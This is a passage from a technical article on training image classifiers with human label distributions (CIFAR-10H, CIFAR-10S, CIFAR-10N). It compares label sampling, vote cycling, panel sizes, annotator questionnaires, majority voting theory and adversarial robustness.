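| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | AutoAttack | 8 | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' network classifies 93.7% of unattacked images correctly, about one percentage point less than the ordinary network in the table. But each step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, and they trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling up the same method would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they consider impractical.

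### Could human labels help adversarial training?

Adversarial training already uses soft labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.1 for their record-setting network. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) combines adversarial training with labels softened by a formula. *Soften to Defend* (2024) uses the network's own predictions to help soften the labels, and accuracy improved under both PGD and AutoAttack. Human distributions would have to outperform these cheaper methods to be worth collecting for this purpose.

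*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a reason to think human label distributions might protect against adversarial attack. It argues that training labels should approach each image's true distribution instead of spreading probability evenly, and cites earlier evidence that human annotators' mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones. But it then uses a network to imitate annotators. As of 2026, no known study has used CIFAR-10H's actual votes in adversarial training and tested the result with AutoAttack.

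Such an experiment would need the right label for each attacked image, which may differ from the votes on the original because an attack can change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three gave the original label for about 64% of them. The team judged 727 images, or 7% of the full test set, to be invalid because they no longer showed the labeled class clearly enough. In 39% of these invalid images, most of the viewers made the same mistake as the network. Three viewers from the same team are a small sample, but if they are typical, the votes on the original would be the wrong target for some attacked images. Early results suggested that the attacks used in training also create invalid images.

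Images that people disagree about cause a related problem. If 26 annotators see a cat and 25 see a dog, a barely visible change could reasonably make dog the majority label, yet the standard test counts a classifier's switch to dog as an error. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the CIFAR-10H votes to identify such images, not as training labels. It reports that letting a classifier decline to answer where human labels are very uncertain can make it more robust. That gain comes from classifying fewer images, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies in the table, where every network must classify every image.

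## How many human labels does each image need, and how should they reach the network?

CIFAR-10H was affordable because it covers only 10,000 images. Workers earned $1.50 for labeling 200 test images, or 0.75 cents per judgment. At 51 judgments per image, their pay came to about 38 cents per image and just under $4,000 for the whole dataset. At the same rate, collecting 51 judgments for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cost about $19,000. Doing the same for ImageNet's training set would cost at least $380,000, even if people could choose among 1,000 classes as quickly as among ten.

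The reason to collect many votes is that a small panel gives a poor estimate of how people in general would answer. If a share p of all possible annotators would choose a class, and m of them vote, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

Halving the error takes four times as many votes. The table illustrates this with an image that 70% of people would call a cat and 30% would call a dog.

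| Votes | Standard error of the cat share | Chance that all votes agree | Chance that "dog" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 16% |
| 11 | 0.14 | 2% | 8% |
| 25 | 0.09 | under 1% | 2% |
| 51 | 0.06 | under 1% | under 1% |

With five votes each, about one such image in six looks clear because all five votes agree, and about as many get the wrong majority label. But these errors partly cancel when a network learns from thousands of images. If 1,000 similar cat images each get five votes, the 5,000 votes measure the 70% share to within about one percentage point. A network that learns what the images have in common will predict something close to 70%, even though most individual targets are far from it. The errors do more harm if the network memorizes each image's target, and how easily it can do that depends partly on how the votes reach it.

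### Three ways to deliver the votes

The usual method puts the whole distribution into the loss, so an image with 30 votes for cat, 15 for dog and 6 for deer has the same three-way target in every epoch. Label sampling draws one class from that distribution at the start of each epoch and trains on it as a one-hot label. Vote cycling shuffles each image's recorded votes once, then uses one per epoch in that order, starting again when they run out. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared all three on CIFAR-10H.

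Training on the full human distribution p and training on labels sampled from it give the same average gradient. In both cases, the gradient is the prediction q minus the target. A sampled target is 1 for the drawn class and 0 for every other class. Class c is drawn with probability p(c), so the average target is p and the average gradient is q − p. The table shows this calculation for model A from the first section, which predicts 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer.

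| Label drawn | How often | Gradient for cat | Gradient for dog | Gradient for deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 59% | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Dog | 29% | +0.60 | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| Deer | 12% | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Weighted average | | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The last row is also the gradient from the full distribution, which barely changes model A. Sampling instead pushes it hard in a different direction from one epoch to the next. The variance of each class's gradient is p(c)(1 − p(c)), and over all the classes sampling adds

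1 − Σ p(c)²

to the average squared length of the gradient. For the 30–15–6 image this is 0.55. For a 50–1 vote it is 0.04, and for a unanimous vote it is zero. Sampling therefore adds noise only on images that people disagree about. In the trained networks, the rank correlation between an image's label entropy and the variance of the gradient in the last layer averaged 0.94.

Cycling reproduces the recorded vote shares more exactly than sampling. Over this experiment's 200 epochs, it uses each of an image's 51 votes three or four times. With sampling, the share of "dog" labels in 200 draws has a standard error of about three percentage points. But cycling needs the vote counts, while sampling also works when only the percentages are available. Neither method changes the number of examples in an epoch. Repeating labels does, which may explain the higher accuracy that Uma and colleagues found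 with it.

When all the votes were available, there was no measurable difference between sampling labels, cycling through them and training on the full distributions. Over ten runs, sampling gave a soft cross-entropy of 0.505 and an accuracy of 87.0%, while full distributions gave 0.510 and 86.9%. Cycling gave 0.494 and 87.1% over five runs, well within the variation between runs. Peterson and colleagues had also found that sampled labels and full distributions gave equal losses on held-out votes.

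### Training with fewer votes

To test smaller panels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes for each image from its recorded shares and trained five networks for each combination of panel size and method. The table gives the soft cross-entropy (lower is better). They ran cycling a second time with the votes in a different order to check whether the order matters.

| Method | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
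|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution in the loss | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Label sampling | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Vote cycling | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Vote cycling, other order | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

With any of these methods, networks trained on five votes per image fit people's answers much better than networks trained on the majority label of all the votes, about 51 per image. The majority-label networks had a soft cross-entropy of 0.728 in the main comparison. Going from 5 votes to 25 lowered the loss by only about another 0.05.

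One-hot delivery beat the distribution in all 12 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.04. A likely reason is that a fixed target is easier to memorize than a label that keeps changing. If three of five annotators said cat, the distribution gives the network the same 60% in every epoch, and a large enough network can learn to output 60% for that image alone. The gains were somewhat larger on images whose small sample of votes was further from the full distribution, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

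Winning all 12 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. With five paired runs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031. A Holm correction for 12 comparisons requires at least one p-value below 0.0042, so no result could have passed, however consistent the runs were. Eight paired runs would have made passing possible. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all three one-hot methods in a column are compared with the same five distribution runs. If those distribution runs were unlucky, all three one-hot methods would look good.

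Something similar may have happened with 50 votes. The average advantage of one-hot delivery in the table is as large with 50 votes (0.037) as with 10, and larger than with 5 (0.026), although Gheibi and Ghazizadeh conclude that it helps when votes are few and makes no difference when there are many. The advantage disappears only in the separate experiment with the complete recorded distributions, where the distribution method scored 0.510 instead of 0.563. Fifty votes drawn at random are a little worse than the recorded ones because a lone dissenting vote has a 37% chance of being left out, but that affects every method, and the distribution method also did worse with 50 votes than with 25. The sweep therefore supports one-hot delivery as a reasonable default for small panels, but it doesn't establish where the advantage ends.

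How often a new label is drawn matters much more than the choice between sampling and cycling. Keeping each sampled label for 5 epochs before drawing another raised soft cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.546. It reached 0.605 with 10 epochs and 0.669 with 50, which is most of the way to the result for majority labels. At 50 epochs per label, the network trains on only four labels per image and has time to fit each one.

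The small panels were also simulated by drawing each image's votes at random from a large pool. Every vote came from CIFAR-10H workers, who had passed the practice rounds. In a real project with five annotators, the same few people may label hundreds of images each, and their habits would affect all of those labels in the same way.

### Flatter minima

Label sampling and training on distributions lead to networks that differ in how sharply the loss curves upward around the final weights, which test scores don't measure. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that the curvature in the steepest direction was 105 after label sampling and 242 after training on distributions. Small changes to the weights affect the loss less in a flatter minimum, and some researchers associate flatness with better generalization.

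These results give little support to that association. With full distributions, the flatter networks had the same test loss as the sharper ones. The flattest networks, with a curvature of 18, were trained on shuffled votes and had learned almost nothing. Randomness in the draws can't fully explain the flatness, because cycling follows a fixed order and produced minima just as flat as sampling did.

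The sampled networks were slightly better at recognizing images from outside CIFAR-10. Their confidence scores correctly ranked a random pair of one CIFAR-10 image and one CIFAR-100 image 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the networks trained on distributions. The sampled networks also came within 5% of their best loss about 36 epochs sooner, which may be the more useful benefit.

### Asking each annotator for probabilities

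A click records only a person's first choice, so many people have to click before their doubts show up in the vote shares. Collins and colleagues tried to get the same information from fewer people by asking each one how sure they were. They recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected 6,200 answers on 1,000 CIFAR-10H images, about six per image. Most images in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, are ones the original annotators had disagreed on.

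For each image, annotators chose the most likely class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could do the same for a second class, and they ticked every class to which the image definitely did not belong. Collins and colleagues also asked them to consider how 100 other workers would answer, because earlier research had found that this produces more representative responses.

Annotators usually leave some probability unassigned. Suppose an annotator gives truck 70% and automobile 20%, and rules out everything else except ship and airplane. The remaining 10% is split equally between those two classes, 5% each. If the annotator had ruled nothing out, it would be spread over all eight other classes, 1.25% each. If the stated probabilities already add up to 100% but the annotator left other classes open, those classes still get a small share. The image's label is the average of its annotators'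 distributions.

In the experiment that changed the labels on 900 training images, six CIFAR-10S answers per image worked about as well as 51 CIFAR-10H clicks. Soft cross-entropy on held-out CIFAR-10H votes was 1.37 ± 0.07 with CIFAR-10S labels and 1.33 ± 0.07 with CIFAR-10H labels. When the network instead received one annotator's answer at a time, drawn at random for each batch, the figures were 1.28 ± 0.06 and 1.29 ± 0.08, respectively. This sampling gave slightly lower cross-entropy with both datasets, in line with Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's sweep, but the intervals overlap.

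Using fewer annotators didn't reduce the total answering time. An answer with probabilities took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click on the same images in CIFAR-10H. Six answers therefore take 192 seconds per image, and 51 clicks take 92. The click time excludes practice rounds, though. If CIFAR-10H's whole 15-minute session is divided among its 200 test images, 51 judgments took about 230 seconds of paid time. Collins and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for their sessions, so it isn't certain which method takes more paid time overall.

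Annotators may spend much of their time on details that the network doesn't need. Collins and colleagues built simpler labels by ignoring parts of the answers, and again gave the network one annotator's answer at a time.

| Information per image | Estimated time | Soft cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 annotators: top class and its probability | 77 s | 1.32 ± 0.08 | 0.187 |
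| 6 annotators: top two classes, no probabilities | 77 s | 1.30 ± 0.06 | 0.180 |
| 6 annotators: top two classes with probabilities | 154 s | 1.29 ± 0.10 | 0.180 |
| 6 annotators: the same, plus ruled-out classes | 192 s | 1.28 ± 0.06 | 0.184 |
| 51 annotators: one click each | 92 s | 1.29 ± 0.08 | 0.194 |

All the intervals for cross-entropy overlap. Naming only the two most likely classes, treated as equally likely, did about as well as the full questionnaire and would take less time than 51 clicks. The times are rough because Collins and colleagues timed only the whole questionnaire and assumed that each of its five parts took a fifth of the total. They conclude that the probabilities are useful, and the average cross-entropies in the table all move in the direction that supports this, but no step is larger than its uncertainty.

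A simpler question would also avoid the problem that people aren't good at stating probabilities. Sugiyama and Uchida raise this objection to CIFAR-10S, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that 50% may mean different things to different annotators. Sugiyama and Uchida's own method adds only one piece of information to each ordinary label. They point out that some labels can't be collected repeatedly because they come from observing a one-time event.

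Detailed answers make the most sense for tasks with few qualified annotators. A hospital that can find only two specialists can't collect 51 votes per image. With one annotator per image, the loss after an FGSM attack was 12.6 when training on CIFAR-10S answers and 19.2 when training on CIFAR-10H clicks, since a single click gives only a one-hot label. But no specialists took part in the study, and ruling out classes one by one would be impractical if there were hundreds of classes.

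### When majority voting is the better choice

All of these methods keep the disagreement in the training data. Cheng, Asi and Duchi, in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out mathematically when that should beat majority voting. Their model has two classes. An image is a list of features x, and a list of weights θ gives it a score, θ · x, whose sign determines its true class. Each of m labelers independently gives the label +1 with probability

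1 / (1 + e^(−θ · x))

so people nearly always agree when the score is far from zero and split evenly when it is close to zero. The task is to recover θ from n labeled images using logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind. The direction of θ determines which class the classifier chooses, and its length determines how confident the classifier is.

If the features follow a normal distribution, training on every vote gives the classifier's weight vector the right direction and length, and the variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm), where n is the number of images and m is the number of votes per image. With majority labels, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/(n√m). Ignoring constants, collecting 51 votes per image instead of one divides the variance by 51 if the classifier uses every vote, but only by about 7 if it uses the majority label.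 Majority voting would therefore need about seven times as many images to do equally well.

The votes are less informative because a majority label adds information only when the vote could have gone either way. If 70% of people would choose +1, the majority of a 51-person panel will almost always be +1, just as it would if the share were 90%. Only images within a few percentage points of an even split have uncertain majorities, and the fraction of such images shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the panel size m grows.

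Majority labels also make the fitted weights too large, by a factor that grows with √m. With 51 labelers, the scores are about 7 times too large, again ignoring a constant, so an image that should get a probability of 60% gets about 95%. The majority labels alone can't reveal this error, because the same labels could have come from a few reliable people or many unreliable ones, and the right confidence differs between the two.

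The advantage of keeping every vote over majority voting depends on how hard the images are. If nearly all of them are close to an even split, majority voting does almost as well, because each panel's decision is still informative. If very few are, a larger panel can make the majority-vote classifier less stable, because the labels then separate the two classes perfectly and logistic regression has no finite best fit.

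Majority voting works better than using every vote when the assumed formula for the votes is wrong, for instance when labelers differ in reliability but the classifier treats them all alike. Using every vote then leaves an error that doesn't shrink as labelers are added, while majority voting keeps improving at its slower rate. A classifier trained on majority labels is still overconfident, so they are preferable here only when the task is to name the class. Cheng and colleagues also show that estimating each labeler's reliability, and correcting for it when using all the votes, restores the faster rate.

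These rates don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10H because a neural network can fit far more complicated patterns than one list of weights. The theory also assumes that on every image, each labeler is at least as likely to be right as wrong, so it doesn't cover errors that most people share, such as mistaking a young horse for a deer.

In experiments that stay close to the theory, Cheng and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 to extract features from CIFAR-10H images, reduced them to 40 numbers per image, and fitted logistic regression to yes-or-no questions such as "cat or not?". On the full dataset, using all the votes instead of only the majority vote made little difference. Annotators were unanimous on any single question for more than 80% of the images, and the two methods are identical there. On a harder set of 441 images, where at most 90% of annotators agreed, both methods improved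 as the number of labelers rose from 1 to 45. Using all the votes gave fewer errors and better calibration on this set. The researchers counted errors against individual people's answers, so the results show how well each method predicts those answers, not how well it recovers the original label.

They found the same pattern on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph. In a larger test on CIFAR-10, keeping every vote also beat two established methods that estimate annotators' reliability, but they simulated the annotators with exactly the formula that the classifier assumed.

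### More labels per image, or more images?

For a fixed budget, every extra vote on one image means a label that another image doesn't get. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, approached the choice by counting what a label reveals about similarity. They treat each image and each class as a point in space, and count how many statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z" follow from the labels. With n images and k equally common classes, the counts are

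hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2) / 2

They then divide by the number of such statements that could be made about all the points. With ten classes and one image per class, soft labels determine 26% of the statements and hard labels 5%. With 100 classes and one image per class, soft labels determine 25% and hard labels 0.5%. With ten classes and 10,000 images, soft labels determine only 0.1% and hard labels 0.02%.

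Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that soft labels are most valuable when there are few images and many classes, and that hard labels are good enough for very large datasets. They report support from simulations and from experiments with over a million human annotations. By their own count, though, soft labels determine about five times as many statements as hard ones at either dataset size in the ten-class example. Whether soft labels are worth paying for also depends on their price. The paper assumes that a soft label costs k times as much as a hard one, where k is the number of classes. That would be 10 times as much for CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10H collected 51 clicks per image.

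Their soft labels also carry more information than vote shares, because they are exact and rank all the classes for every image. With vote shares, if 48 people say cat and 3 say dog, the other eight classes are tied at zero, and a unanimous vote adds nothing to a hard label. So the formula overstates what CIFAR-10H's votes add.

*Is one annotation enough?* (2022) reports a test of the choice on real votes. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues assembled ten image datasets with several annotations per image, including CIFAR-10H and sets of images showing plankton, seafloor life, injuries on pigs and turkeys, and medical scans. Average agreement with the majority ranged from 65% for the pigs to 95% for CIFAR-10H. They measured the budget in labels per training and validation image, trained a fixed type of network on the labels, and compared its predictions with the vote shares on held-out images.

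Median accuracy rose from about 55% with the smallest budget to about 69% with one label for every image. Using up to ten labels per image raised it only to about 72%. Labeling more images was therefore much more valuable at first, and repeated labels added little for up to ten times as much labeling. The effect of repeated labels may be understated, because the ten labels were drawn at random from the recorded annotations. The seafloor images had fewer than five annotations each on average, so the ten draws often repeated the same annotations.

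The most direct comparison kept the average at one label per image, giving one label to every image, two to half of them, five to a fifth, or ten to a tenth. A method called Pseudo-Label filled in the unlabeled images using a network's own predictions. Accuracy was highest when every image had one label. With hard labels, the KL divergence from the human votes was also lowest in that case, but with soft labels it was lower when a fifth of the images had five labels or a tenth had ten. So the best way to spend a fixed labeling budget depends on whether the classifier has to name the right class or predict how people will disagree. Only this one method was tested, and the ranking might differ for the other nineteen.

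When labels were few, several methods for improving them, including some that learned from unlabeled images, fitted the votes better than plain training did. With ten labels per image, none of the methods beat simply training on the vote shares. But Schmarje and colleagues had chosen the network's settings to suit plain training with ten labels per image, which gave it an advantage in that comparison.

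*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* describes CIFAR-10N, which has three labels from different Mechanical Turk workers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. These 150,000 labels are less than a third of CIFAR-10H's total but cover five times as many images. The base pay was 3 cents for ten images, so all the labels cost $450 plus bonuses. CIFAR-10N did not relabel the test images, so a network trained on its votes could be tested against the original test labels or CIFAR-10H's votes.

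Individual CIFAR-10N labels were cheaper but differed from the original CIFAR-10 labels 17% to 18% of the time, compared with about 5% for CIFAR-10H. Taking the majority of three reduced this to 9.0%, still worse than a single CIFAR-10H label, even though three CIFAR-10N labels cost slightly more than one from CIFAR-10H. CIFAR-10H's workers had to pass practice rounds and attention checks, whereas CIFAR-10N excluded only workers whose answers followed an obvious pattern and paid bonuses for completing more tasks than average. Choosing and training annotators can therefore improve label quality more than collecting three times as many labels.

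All three workers agreed on 60.3% of the images. They agreed on the original label for 59.8% and on a different one for about 240 images. If every image had been equally easy to mislabel, all three would have matched the original label on only 56%, so the mistakes were somewhat concentrated on particular images. Three votes are too few to identify those images reliably, because an ambiguous picture and a careless click can both produce a two-to-one split.

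One compromise is to collect a few votes on every image and add more where people disagree. Collins and colleagues suggest choosing images for their longer questionnaire this way. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) collected 1,000 labels per example on a language task, found that far fewer were needed, and proposed a similar approach. The first round would miss some ambiguous images. With five votes, an image that splits people 70 to 30 has a 17% chance of looking unanimous and getting no more votes.

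### Test images may need more votes than training images

One vote per test image, from a randomly chosen annotator, is enough to estimate soft cross-entropy on a large test set. The score is an average over votes, so the estimate is right on average, and having many images removes most of the noise. KL divergence needs more votes per image because it subtracts the label entropy, which small panels underestimate. For an image with a true 70–30 label split, the entropy is 0.61, but the average entropy of five votes is 0.49. A network that predicted exactly 70% and 30% would therefore appear, on average, to have a KL divergence of 0.12 instead of zero. With 51 votes, the error is about 0.01.

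This may have affected the ten-dataset benchmark, which used KL divergence as its main score. The seafloor dataset, with fewer than five annotations per image, had one of the worst fits, perhaps partly because its panels were so small. Small panels also weaken correlations with human entropy, because five votes can't distinguish a slightly ambiguous image from a clear one that one annotator mislabeled. A project could therefore train on a few votes for each of many images and save the large panels for a smaller test set.
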